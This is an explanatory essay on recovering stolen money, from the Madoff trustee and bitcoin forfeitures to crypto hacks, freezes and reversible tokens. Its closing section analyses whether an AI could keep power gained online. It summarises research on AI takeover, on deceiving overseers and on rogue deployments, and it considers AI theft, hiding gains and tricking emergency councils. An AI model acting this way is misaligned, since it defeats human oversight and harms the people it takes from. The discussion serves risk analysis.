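Picard also pursued overseas customers. Fortune (2018) reported that he was trying to revive about 80 lawsuits over as much as $4 billion in fake profits they had withdrawn. An appeal court let him continue in 2019. By 31 January 2026 he had recovered about $15.37 billion from all sources, according to the Madoff Trustee. A large part came from people he accused of ignoring signs of fraud. The estate of the investor Jeffry Picower paid him $5 billion in a settlement, although Picower's family denied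 that he had known about the scheme.

Picard pays out the money in instalments. After the seventeenth, every customer with an accepted claim had received at least 72.848% of the claim, according to *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. The claims exclude fake profits, so this is a share of the principal. Smaller investors recovered a larger share because the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which the American securities industry funds, advanced up to $500,000 on each claim. By the end of 2025, the advances and instalments together had paid every claim of up to about $1.74 million in full.

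The Justice Department ran a separate fund with money from forfeitures. By its last payment in December 2024, 16 years after the collapse, the fund had paid victims more than $4.3 billion, nearly 94% of their losses, according to PYMNTS's *Madoff Victim Fund Makes Final Distribution, With 94% of Fraud Losses Recovered*.

These rates are very high for a fraud of this kind, and they depended on the records. Madoff's customers had names and bank accounts, and their own paperwork showed how much they had withdrawn, so Picard could sue a customer for money she had received in 2007. If Madoff had paid her in bitcoin at an unknown address, Picard would not have known whom to sue.

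### How agents found the keys to the Bitfinex bitcoin

In an American civil forfeiture, the government claims ownership by suing the property itself, which explains case names such as *United States v. Approximately 127,271 Bitcoin*. The government has to show that the property is more likely than not connected with a crime, but it doesn't need to convict anyone. People who think they own the property can file claims. If no claim succeeds, the government can win by default, as it did when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the forfeiture of cryptocurrency accounts that prosecutors had linked to money laundering.

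When the property is bitcoin at a private address, the government also needs the keys. In August 2016 a hacker took about 119,750 bitcoin, then worth about $72 million, from Bitfinex. Over the next five years the thief laundered about a fifth of the coins.

Investigators traced the laundering to Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a married couple in New York. In 2021 agents got a warrant for Lichtenstein's online storage account, but he had encrypted its files. On 31 January 2022 they decrypted one that listed about 2,000 addresses with the private key for each. They used the keys to transfer more than 94,000 bitcoin to the government. These were about 79% of the stolen coins and were by then worth $3.6 billion.

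The warrant allowed the agents to search the account, but they could recover the funds only because Lichtenstein had stored the keys there. If he had instead written the keys on paper and hidden it, searching the account would have recovered nothing. He pleaded guilty in 2023, admitting that he was the hacker, and was later sentenced to five years in prison.

In January 2025, almost eight and a half years after the theft, the court ordered the return of the seized bitcoin to Bitfinex. The exchange had originally spread the loss by cutting all its customers' balances by 36%. It gave them tokens in return, which it bought back or converted into shares within eight months. Customers who had panicked and sold their tokens cheaply complained that Bitfinex was now getting a huge gain from a loss they had borne. People who sold DAO tokens before Ethereum's fork were in a similar position.

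A thief can also give up the keys to stolen coins. In 2020 the United States seized 69,370 bitcoin from a hacker who had stolen them from Silk Road, an online drug market, and prosecutors said the hacker had agreed to hand them over. An investment firm then claimed the coins. On 30 December 2024 a judge refused its request to block their sale, and by then they were worth $6.5 billion (McGrath, 2025).

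### The 127,000 bitcoin with a missing history

In October 2025 the United States filed the largest forfeiture case in its history, against about 127,271 bitcoin worth roughly $15 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), the coins belonged to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. Prosecutors allege that he ran compounds where trafficked workers had to defraud people around the world, and that he laundered the proceeds partly through the bitcoin mining business LuBian. Chen denies the charges.

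The complaint traces the coins in detail until December 2020, when they were at 25 private addresses. Chen kept his own records of the seed phrases, which are lists of words that can be used to reconstruct the keys. The complaint covers what happened next in only two sentences, which state that someone transferred all the bitcoin to other addresses and that the United States now has it. Prosecutors have not explained how the government got the keys.

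Chen's lawyers said in a March 2026 motion that someone stole the coins, according to MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi's $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire*. More than 127,000 bitcoin left the addresses within about two hours. Researchers later found that the software that created the keys may have used only 32 bits of randomness, which allows about 4.3 billion possible starting values. A computer testing a million values per second could try them all in 72 minutes, compared with about ten trillion trillion years for the usual 128 bits. Anyone who noticed the flaw could have worked out the keys without meeting Chen.

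The owners seem not to have known who took the coins. They attached more than 1,400 messages to bitcoin transactions asking for the coins back, but nobody replied. The coins hardly moved again until mid-2024, when somebody sent them to new addresses. A government notice dates the seizure to 23 July 2024, so the United States held the bitcoin for about 15 months before filing the case.

There are several theories about the missing years. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) mentions the possibility that a well-meaning hacker took the coins and gave them to the authorities. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of carrying out the hack. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said it was unclear whether the loss was "a hack, an internal theft, or a government operation". The long pause is consistent with either a government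 in no hurry to sell or a thief afraid to sell.

Prosecutors have a good reason not to explain their method, since doing so might help criminals avoid it. But Chen's lawyers want the judge to order an explanation, which could bear on whether the seizure was lawful. The prosecutors reply that Chen has no right to contest the case.

Families of people killed in the 11 September attacks have also claimed the coins. They have American judgments against Iran and say the coins came from mining there. Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin (BTC)* (2025) records that a judge let hundreds of such claimants go ahead in March 2026. Prosecutors say the link to Iran is very weak. The Rage, a news site, has criticised the government for showing little interest in returning the money to the people the compounds defrauded, since forfeited bitcoin can go into a national reserve.

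Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, and *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reported a further charge there that July. The United States therefore has the bitcoin but not Chen, though a civil forfeiture can continue without him. By March the coins had lost about $6 billion in value while the dispute over them continued.

### Why some thieves give the money back

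Victims can also bargain with a thief. On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending platform on Ethereum, and exchanged it for ether and DAI, a stablecoin without a block list. Euler warned him in a message on the blockchain that unless he returned 90% within 24 hours, it would offer a $1 million reward for information leading to his arrest and the return of the money.

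He let the deadline pass and sent some ether through Tornado Cash. But five days after the theft he began to return money, and later apologised. On 4 April Euler announced that it had recovered everything it could. Ether had risen in price since the theft, so the returned assets were worth more than the original loss.

The money took only three weeks to recover, compared with eight and a half years for Bitfinex, even though nobody could have frozen most of it. The offer to let him keep 10%, about $20 million, can't have been enough by itself, since even a one-in-five chance of keeping the whole $197 million was worth $39 million. The threat of arrest must have made up the difference, or perhaps he felt guilty. Investigators were looking for him, and anyone could follow his coins on the blockchain, so he would have had to worry for as long as he kept them.

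The Liquid network recovered a larger sum in September 2026. Liquid issues tokens backed by bitcoin, which a group of companies keeps in a shared wallet. Hackers drained about $320 million from the wallet and then sent back 3,400 bitcoin, according to *Liquid Hackers Return Most of $320M Bitcoin Haul* (Ofonagoro, 2026). As of 8 September, they had not returned about $47 million, or 15% of the total.

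The network couldn't freeze the bitcoin, so its leverage most likely came from the difficulty of spending roughly 4,000 stolen bitcoin under public scrutiny. Exchanges might freeze any deposit, and services that hide the trail of coins may struggle to handle so much at once. A thief may therefore prefer a smaller sum that he can spend. It is less clear whether the deal let the hackers keep the missing 15% or they just hadn't returned it.

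Thieves have good reason to doubt these bargains, because a victim can't promise that the authorities won't prosecute. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drained about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform. He offered to return about $67 million if its token holders agreed not to pursue criminal charges, and they voted to accept. American prosecutors charged him that December anyway. A jury convicted him in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict the following year.

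Paying thieves to return money may also encourage more theft. If attackers expect to keep 10% or 15% of what they steal with little risk of prison, exploiting a flaw can look much more profitable than reporting it.

### Hostile states, unknown holders and cost

The North Korean hackers blamed for the Binance theft work for their own government, so they have little reason to fear arrest and can ignore an American judge. The US Department of Justice can pursue their frozen USDC because Circle will obey the court, but there is nobody a judge could usefully order to return the ether and bitcoin the hackers still control.

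Some companies also don't respond to legal requests from other countries. The complaint against Chen's bitcoin describes a Chinese exchange that became popular with criminals because it doesn't answer American requests. Prince Group's executives had discussed this advantage among themselves.

Courts in different countries can obstruct each other even when they are on friendly terms. After a raid in 2018, British police seized about 61,000 bitcoin linked to Qian Zhimin, who had run an investment fraud in China. In October 2026, a court in Tianjin accepted a case seeking to confiscate the same coins, then worth about $5.1 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*. The Tianjin court can't move the coins because Britain holds the keys.

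The same month, the High Court in London ruled on what Qian's victims could claim. U.Today's *UK Court Drops Key Ruling in Massive 61,000-Bitcoin Case* reports that around 16,000 of them may get only their original investment plus interest, and not the gain from bitcoin's enormous price rise. Even if they recover all the yuan they paid, they could therefore receive only a small part of what the police seized.

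Finding the owners can take years too. In 2017 the American authorities seized the servers of BTC-e, an exchange they accused of laundering money. *United States v. All Virtual Currency Held in the BTC-e Operating Wallets* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dealt with a plan to email about 300,000 addresses to tell former customers they could file claims. Many of those customers have presumably changed their email address since 2017, and some may be unwilling to justify their use of BTC-e to an American court.

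Most victims never get to court because they can't afford it. An applicant for a freezing order must pay lawyers and tracing experts before she knows whether any money is left. She must also promise to cover the harm from a mistaken order, which could cost her more than the theft. For a loss of $20,000, the first hearing alone may cost more than she could recover. Madoff's victims were unusually lucky because SIPC paid the trustee's legal bills, so none of the costs came out of the money recovered for them.

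## How the time before a freeze decides what can be recovered

A court can take years to decide who owns stolen money if the money has been frozen. Before the freeze, the thief is usually converting it into something that no record-keeper can block, for example by selling stablecoins for ether or withdrawing a bank balance in cash. The amount a freeze stops depends on what the thief took, who can block it and how much the thief has already converted.

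### A rough estimate

Start by dividing the haul into kinds of asset, such as USDC, ether and bank balances. For each kind, multiply:

- its share of the haul (w)
- the chance that its record-keeper acts (p)
- the share the thief hasn't yet converted when it acts (u)

The sum of these products, w × p × u, is the expected share of the haul that a freeze will stop. If the thief converts half of what remains every h hours, u = (1/2)^(t/h) after t hours.

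In an invented example, a thief takes $100 million, half in a stablecoin and half in ether. The stablecoin's issuer freezes the thief's coins with probability 0.9, and nobody can freeze the ether. The thief converts half of his remaining stablecoins every two hours. After 40 minutes he still has 79% of them, so attempting a freeze then stops, on average, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.79, or about 36% of the stolen money. After six hours he has 12.5% of the stablecoins left, and the average falls to about 6%. After a day it is 0.01%, about $11,000.

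The 36% is an average. The issuer freezes about $40 million nine times in ten and nothing otherwise.

The table keeps everything else the same but changes how fast the thief works:

| Freeze after | Converts half every 20 minutes | Every 2 hours | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 11% | 36% | 44% |
| 6 hours | Almost nothing | 6% | 38% |
| 1 day | Almost nothing | 0.01% | 22.5% |

In a large theft, thieves could plausibly convert half of the remaining stolen funds every two hours. Issuers froze about 78% of the stablecoins taken from Binance. If they had frozen them all after 40 minutes, and the thieves had already converted the other 22%, that would be a rate of half the remainder roughly every 1 hour 50 minutes.

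### Which number matters most

Even an instant freeze can't stop more than 45% of the haul in this example, because half of it is ether and the issuer may not act. When the response is fast, the mix of assets matters more than a few minutes' delay. At 40 minutes, cutting the stablecoins' share by a tenth lowers the amount stopped by a tenth, but waiting a tenth longer lowers it by only about 2%. At six hours, waiting a tenth longer lowers it by 19%. With a two-hour halving time, a given percentage change in delay starts to matter more than the same change in the stablecoins' share just before three hours.

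The mix can also make speed almost irrelevant, as it did at Bybit, where early efforts froze 3% of the money, compared with 42% at Binance.

The chance p that the record-keeper acts is easy to overestimate. On 1 April 2026, North Korean hackers took $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. According to TRM Labs, they exchanged the stolen tokens for USDC, moved most of the money to Ethereum within hours and bought ether there. Circle, which issues USDC, could have frozen much of the money before the hackers bought ether, but Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) report in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* that it declined to do so without an order from a court or the police. For this theft, p was therefore zero no matter how quickly anyone noticed.

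### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula treats its inputs as independent, but thieves have reason to make them depend on each other. A thief who expects a quick freeze can steal ether instead of freezable tokens, or sell the freezable tokens first. In November 2026 a thief took $12 million from Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the thief immediately exchanged the tokens for ether and sent it through Tornado Cash, which put it out of the issuers' reach.

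A freeze can also lead thieves to convert whatever it misses more quickly. After Arbitrum's council moved some of the KelpDAO thieves' ether in April, the thieves rushed to exchange about $175 million of their remaining ether for bitcoin, mostly through THORChain, according to TRM Labs. The halving time before the first freeze may therefore be a poor guide to the halving time after it. Issuers and exchanges have a reason to act at the same time, because the first freeze warns the thief that others may follow.

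The estimate includes only the money that the first response can stop, so it is too low when a thief later moves funds back to where they can be frozen, for example by depositing ether at an exchange.

### How much of the stolen money comes back

The fullest count for 2025 is in Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026). The company, which sells tracing software, counted 255 thefts worth $4.04 billion. It reported that 9.5% of the money was frozen and 6.5% was returned.

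Even the 9.5% figure is too high, because it includes about $84 million stolen from the exchange Nobitex that was never frozen. The hackers deliberately destroyed that money by sending it to addresses nobody can use. Leaving it out lowers the frozen share to about 7.4%, and more than half of the remaining frozen money is the $162 million that Sui's validators froze after the Cetus theft. Excluding Nobitex, Cetus and Bybit, the frozen share was only about 3%.

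The figures for 2026 differ much more. Sypalo and Syrotin, who work for Global Ledger, found that victims got back 10.9% of the money stolen in the first half of the year, up from 4.6% a year earlier. The security company Blockaid found that only 0.8% of the money stolen in 60 attacks between January and August had been returned by 2 September, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026).

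| Compiler | Period | Thefts | Stolen | Frozen | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ledger | 2025 | 255 | $4.04 billion | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | January–June 2026 | 224 | $1.32 billion | – | 10.9% |
| Blockaid, from Radar Digital | January–August 2026 | 60 | $1.18 billion | 6.9% | 0.8% |

Sypalo and Syrotin's count works out to about $143 million returned, and Blockaid's to $9.8 million. A difference in definitions could explain about half the gap. Blockaid lists frozen money separately, whereas Sypalo and Syrotin may have counted as returned the $71 million that Arbitrum's council secured. Blockaid's sample is also much smaller, so it may have missed some negotiated returns. Sypalo and Syrotin mention three thefts in which the attackers kept about 10% and gave back the rest.

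Estimates of the total stolen differ. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counts 207 thefts totalling less than $1 billion for the half-year, while Sypalo and Syrotin count $1.32 billion. Using TRM Labs' total, the same $143 million would be a recovery rate of over 14%.

One large theft can greatly change any of these rates. Across the 60 attacks in Blockaid's sample, frozen and returned money together came to 7.7% of the total. Including the Binance theft in October would have raised that figure to about 37% without changing anything for the victims of the other 60. Only five of those 60 attacks led to any freeze or recovery. That number is probably more useful to a victim who isn't a major exchange, though it covers only attacks big enough for a security company to study.

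Blockaid also found that protocols, their governing bodies and validators had secured $90.4 million of the $91.2 million frozen or returned. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges therefore secured almost none of the money in those eight months, although they accounted for nearly all the money frozen after the Binance theft.

Another $287 million in Blockaid's sample was at known addresses where nobody could block it. Most of this was ether held by the Drift thieves. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that in November they sent 25,700 ether to Tornado Cash within two hours and had 81,864 left. The total is almost exactly the 107,000 ether Blockaid had found at three addresses. The transfers came more than seven months after the theft and followed two months of inactivity. Investigators had plenty of time to watch the money but no way to stop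 it. Global Ledger classed nearly half of the money stolen in 2025 as unspent, and much of that may be just as hard to recover.

### How fast thieves move

Blockaid found a median of 17 minutes between a theft and the first transfer of the proceeds. In 13 of the 59 thefts with usable data, the thief moved money within a minute. Global Ledger gives an average of about 17 hours for 2025. The two figures cover different years and samples, but much of the difference probably comes from the few thieves who wait for days, which raises the average but not the median. Global Ledger also found that 58% of thieves in the second half of 2025 moved money within 15 minutes, and its fastest case took two seconds.

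In about 76% of the 2025 thefts, the thieves moved the money before the theft became public. They took an average of 5.2 days to make their first deposit at an exchange or a mixer such as Tornado Cash, and 9.3 days to make their last. In 28% of cases, though, they made the last deposit within a day.

The estimate depends on how quickly the thief exchanges stablecoins for ether, which these averages don't measure. The first transfer may only move the stablecoins to another of the thief's addresses, where the issuer can still block them, and the first deposit at a mixer may come long after the exchange.

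Victims have become quicker to report thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin found that the average time from theft to public disclosure fell from 37.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 17.7 hours a year later. The average time from disclosure to the first deposit at an exchange or mixer grew from 50.8 to 75.5 hours, mostly because disclosure came earlier. Sypalo and Syrotin suggest that earlier publicity makes thieves wait longer, but adding the two stages shows that the total time from theft to deposit rose only from 88 to 93 hours.

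That still gives investigators more time. Sypalo and Syrotin say their data don't prove that faster disclosure caused the higher recovery rate, and the negotiated returns are one reason for caution.

Global Ledger also estimates that exchanges could stop about 98% of cases if the victim reported the theft within ten minutes, somebody labelled the thief's addresses within another ten, and exchanges then blocked deposits within seconds. If the report took 24 hours and the labelling four, they could still stop half. In practice, reports take about a day and a half and labelling takes one to two weeks.

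These targets make slow responses look much more effective than in the invented example, where a freeze after 28 hours would save less than $3,000 of the $100 million. The thief in the example sells stablecoins over a few hours, while many of the thieves Global Ledger studied took days to reach an exchange or mixer. Global Ledger's percentages also count cases rather than dollars, and blocking deposits does not affect ether that stays at a private address. The company also has an interest in the results because it advertises labelling within an hour.

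### Tokens with a dispute period

Designers can also allow more time to respond to a theft by delaying the point at which transfers become final. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin suggested that somebody issue a "Reversible Ether" whose transfers a group could undo for a limited number of days. Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, described how this might work for the two most common kinds of Ethereum token: interchangeable ones such as stablecoins, and NFTs, which are unique and often represent digital art.

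They suggest a dispute period of about four days. A claim would go through these steps:

1. The victim submits evidence of the theft and puts down a deposit.
2. Software picks judges at random from a large pool, perhaps 12 of them, who decide within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens.
3. If they agree, the token's contract finds the tokens and freezes them wherever they are.
4. Both sides present evidence at a trial, which may last months. The judges then return the tokens or release them.

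The contract cannot freeze a transfer older than the dispute period. If the judges need two days, the victim has only about two days to notice the theft and file a claim.

A stolen NFT is easy to find, but a thief can split ordinary tokens among many addresses. The contract first freezes whatever is left at the thief's address. If that isn't enough, it turns to the people the thief paid, starting with the most recent payment, and repeats this at each address down the line. Suppose a trader has 10 tokens, receives 10 stolen ones, then pays 10 to Alice and later 10 to Bob. The contract freezes Bob's 10 and none of Alice's. This seems unfair to Bob, but nobody can tell which of the trader's tokens were stolen. Wang and colleagues also show that dividing the burden equally among recipients can freeze too little in some cases. The whole search happens in one transaction, so the thief can't move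 tokens during it.

In the estimate, the dispute period keeps u close to 100% for four days. The thief can transfer the tokens, but anyone who sells him ether for them risks losing the tokens to an earlier victim and will want to wait until the period ends.

Honest people have to wait as well. A designer who receives $1,000 in reversible tokens on Monday may not be able to exchange them for ether until Friday. She can exchange them immediately for another reversible token, because if hers turn out to be stolen, the other trader can ask for his own back. That would put pressure on issuers of other tokens to make them reversible too. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen NFT loses it, and exchanges may have to answer false claims from their customers.

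An earlier proposal let the sender recall a payment at any time for 30 days. A customer could have waited until a designer finished the work on day 28 and then taken the money back. Requiring evidence and judges reduces that danger, but makes the system depend on judges.

### Paying to skip the wait

In *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), two of whom worked at Circle, tried to reduce the drawbacks of waiting. Their version is an optional wrapper around an existing token, with a 24-hour dispute period. They expected automated exchanges and lending platforms to refuse tokens that somebody might still claim, because the platforms' software can't handle deposits that disappear.

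Their solution is a pool of money from investors who accept the risk of a clawback for a fee. If independent raters put that risk at 2%, the designer could exchange $1,000 in recent tokens for $980 in ordinary ones. She would get less if the pool ran short of tokens that are past the dispute period. If the target is for half the pool's tokens to be past that period and only 40% are, she gets 0.98 × 0.4/0.5 × $1,000, or $784, so the shortage costs her $196, compared with $20 for the clawback risk.

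The pool would also be an obvious way for a thief to cash out. The raters should reject him after a theft, but he could get a rating just before it, while his address still looked clean, and use it afterwards. To prevent this, each address has a counter that goes up whenever tokens enter or leave, and a rating is valid only while the counter stays the same, so the arrival of the stolen tokens cancels it. The rule also stops honest traders from using the pool in some complex transactions that borrow and repay money in one step.

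### When an attacker controls the reversal

Anyone who can take tokens back from a thief can also take them from their rightful owner. Under the 2022 proposal, an attacker who bribed enough judges could take back an honest payment by claiming it was theft. Wang and colleagues try to make bribery harder by hiding the judges' identities, even from each other, until they have voted. Claimants also lose their deposit if the judges reject the claim at the start, which discourages false claims.

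The dispute period limits the damage more firmly, because under the contract even corrupt judges can't act on older transfers. If a shop receives $10,000 a day and keeps it all, the judges could take about four days of income, or $40,000, but not last year's savings. A 30-day period would give victims longer to notice a theft, but it would put $300,000 of the shop's money at risk.

Existing powers often have no such limit. An attacker with enough of Tether's keys could destroy a lawful holder's tokens and issue new ones to himself, and an attacker with nine of the Arbitrum council's signatures could take anybody's ether. Spreading a power among many people makes theft of that power harder but still possible. Moving Chainflip's money was supposed to require 100 of its 150 validators, each holding part of a key, yet White notes that the theft was validly signed.

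An attacker without the keys may still be able to get funds frozen by misleading the people who hold them. Richard Sanders, an investigator quoted by Global Ledger, warns that fast community alerts about stolen money can be abused unless a credible party verifies them. Someone could report a rival's address as a thief's to get exchanges to freeze it. Checking every report properly would prevent this, but would probably take more than ten minutes.

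Drift's hackers deceived members of the platform's security council, who held its emergency powers and could approve major changes. According to TRM Labs, the hackers got members to sign transactions in late March that looked routine. Solana transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. On 27 March Drift also changed the council's rules so that two of its five members could act with no waiting period. Five days later the hackers sent the signed transactions and emptied the platform in about 12 minutes.

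A power to reverse transactions can have the same weakness as the council's more general power. A mandatory one-day delay might have let Drift's staff notice the change and cancel it. But on Arbitrum, a day's public notice would have warned the KelpDAO thieves and given them time to move their ether before Arbitrum's council could take it.

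## Whether an AI could keep power gained only through networks

An AI system that gained money online would have to deal with the same banks, exchanges, token issuers and validators as a human thief. That suggests an argument that people could always take its gains away:

1. Whatever an AI gains over a network is an entry in a record that people keep.
2. People will notice if an AI gains something at their expense.
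3. They can agree to void it.
4. The AI can't stop them.

If all four claims are true, an AI that can act only through networks can't keep power for long once people oppose it. Researchers who write about AI and power have mostly focused instead on how an AI might get money, whether people would notice and how well they would respond, and they disagree about all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, define power as the ability to modify one's environment. By that definition, stolen money gives an AI power only when somebody accepts it in exchange for something, such as work or computing time.

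### Testing the four claims

Bank balances, shares and tokens are all entries in records that somebody can change, although Ethereum's users have only once edited ether balances to return stolen money. An AI could also use a network to obtain things that aren't entries, such as a copy of a drug company's research. The company would still have its files, so there would be no transfer to reverse.

People usually notice a large theft because somebody's money is missing. Slower losses can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, most of the cryptocurrency investors the FBI contacted in 2025 didn't know they were being defrauded. A profitable business that does no obvious harm gives people even less to notice.

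Voiding a gain requires the agreement of whoever controls the ledger entry, which may be one bank or thousands of validators. They don't always agree, even about theft, as in the THORChain vote decided by a one-vote margin. People might unite more readily against an AI that threatened all of them, as most of Ethereum's miners did against The DAO's attacker. But some people would lose money if the AI's gain were voided, and a minority can keep an old version of a ledger running, as Ethereum Classic's miners did.

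The claim that the AI can't stop people is doubtful wherever a few people hold emergency powers. Human hackers tricked members of Drift's security council, so an AI wouldn't need superhuman abilities to do the same.

If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true, as the argument requires, is about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The claims probably aren't independent, because an AI that could hide its gains well would probably also be good at interfering with the response. This makes it more likely that all four are true, but also that several are false at once. If the argument fails, the AI may still lose its power, but people can't count on taking it back.

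### Why some researchers expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They divide the usual worry about AI into two steps: growing capabilities bring AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that the first step can be blocked, so those people try to make very powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting that much power. Voiding an AI's gains falls between the two approaches, since it takes power away after the AI has gained some but before people have lost control.

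Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come largely from ordinary engineering. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and installing "circuit breakers" that stop it when it crosses a limit. A company might let an AI agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 and block any payment that would take the day's total above $50,000. As long as the limit works, the agent can't lose more than $50,000 a day through that account, however clever it is. They also count existing financial controls among the layers of protection against a misaligned AI, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

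Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to extend trust slowly. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run anything important. A system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can also help people detect it.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether there is any real risk at all, though further research might tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the matter. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to a state that gives an AI control of weapons.

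Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case rests on how slowly organisations adopt new technology, which doesn't protect against theft. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. They put their hopes in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, but describe governments' record on it as underwhelming. Their confidence therefore depends partly on work that governments haven't yet done.

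Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions how much power intelligence brings. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American can do this because of the society around him. What he can get from that society depends partly on whether other people employ him, pay him and listen to him, and people may refuse to do any of this for an AI.

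Grace thinks AI systems may well not receive wages, since they presumably don't need them as motivation, and their owners would get the proceeds. In one future she describes, AI systems don't hold property, vote or get paid, and people generally distrust them, which keeps them from gaining much power. She also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

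Unlike a clever person, an AI could run a thousand copies of itself, and Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She writes that if AI systems were together as capable as a million modern civilisations, they probably could take over the world. She presents her objections as gaps in an argument, some of which someone may be able to fill, and still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern".

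In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point, arguing that existing work already deals with her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk avoids them. They also think current alignment techniques are probably too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Even if they are right about that, people might be able to take back what a misaligned AI had gained.

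### Why others doubt it

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI strong enough to defeat any such attempt. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, lists the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Hacking would let it steal money, hardware and infrastructure. Economic productivity would let it earn money for the takeover.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a hacking superpower could presumably get hold of a token issuer's keys or a bank's systems. Almost by definition, it could then stop people from voiding its gains. But this doesn't show what a weaker AI could do, and people may learn to contain weaker systems first.

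Bostrom's scenario also differs from an ordinary theft in its timing. In the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, the AI prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only later. The thieves who stole from Binance revealed themselves as soon as they moved the money.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a wider range of systems, including ones that aren't better than people at everything. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. Some corrections would be easy. For example, a laboratory might notice that a system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the system down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

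According to Carlsmith, how much money such a system could get would depend on its starting position, its abilities, and the constraints and competition it faced. He expects people to be better at detecting and resisting harmful AI than they were in 2021, partly because they will have AI systems of their own. Manufacturing and scientific research can also require a lot of equipment, which people are likely to notice.

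He thinks human correction may well be enough to avert a catastrophe, but he gives several reasons for doubt. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people would catch, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. A system may behave well long after its release because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk. People may also recognise a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

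More recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems for catastrophic risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

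The four companies know their own models well and have good reason to watch them, so METR's conclusion weakens the assumption that people will always notice. It is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will discover bad behaviour before trusting a system with much, because these companies were already using the agents.

But starting a deployment is easier than sustaining one. An AI outside its developer's control would have to keep finding money and computers while people searched for it. METR's conclusion about a minimal deployment doesn't show that an AI could do that.

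### A sudden theft

An AI that stole from an exchange would be in much the same position as the North Korean hackers. Issuers could freeze part of the money, perhaps 42%, as after the Binance theft, or only 3%, as after the Bybit theft. The AI might act faster than human thieves, but issuers could also use AI to detect thefts and respond sooner.

The unfrozen money would buy computing time only if somebody was willing to sell it. Suppose an AI steals $100 million, spends $2 million a month on rented computers and earns nothing more. The money would last 50 months, and freezing 42% of it would still leave enough for 29. The company that owns the computers could stop the AI much sooner by closing its account, provided the company knew which account to close.

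A rented computer, unlike ether at a private address, has an owner who can always turn it off. If the AI were running on other people's computers without paying, as in Carlsmith's harder case, freezing its money would matter much less, and people would have to find and remove its copies.

The threat of arrest, which probably helped persuade Euler's attacker to return the money, might not work either. An AI can't go to prison, although any people who helped it could.

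### Income earned lawfully

Suppose an AI runs an online shop that makes $1 million a year. The profit belongs to the shop's human owner, as Grace would expect. The owner can end the AI's influence by switching it off, without help from a bank or court. But if the shop would make only $600,000 without the AI, switching it off costs the owner $400,000 a year.

The AI doesn't own anything in this example, but it may choose the suppliers, set the prices and decide whom to hire. If the owner approves everything it suggests, the AI has considerable power over the business. Grace's point about ownership is therefore less reassuring when the owner stops making the decisions.

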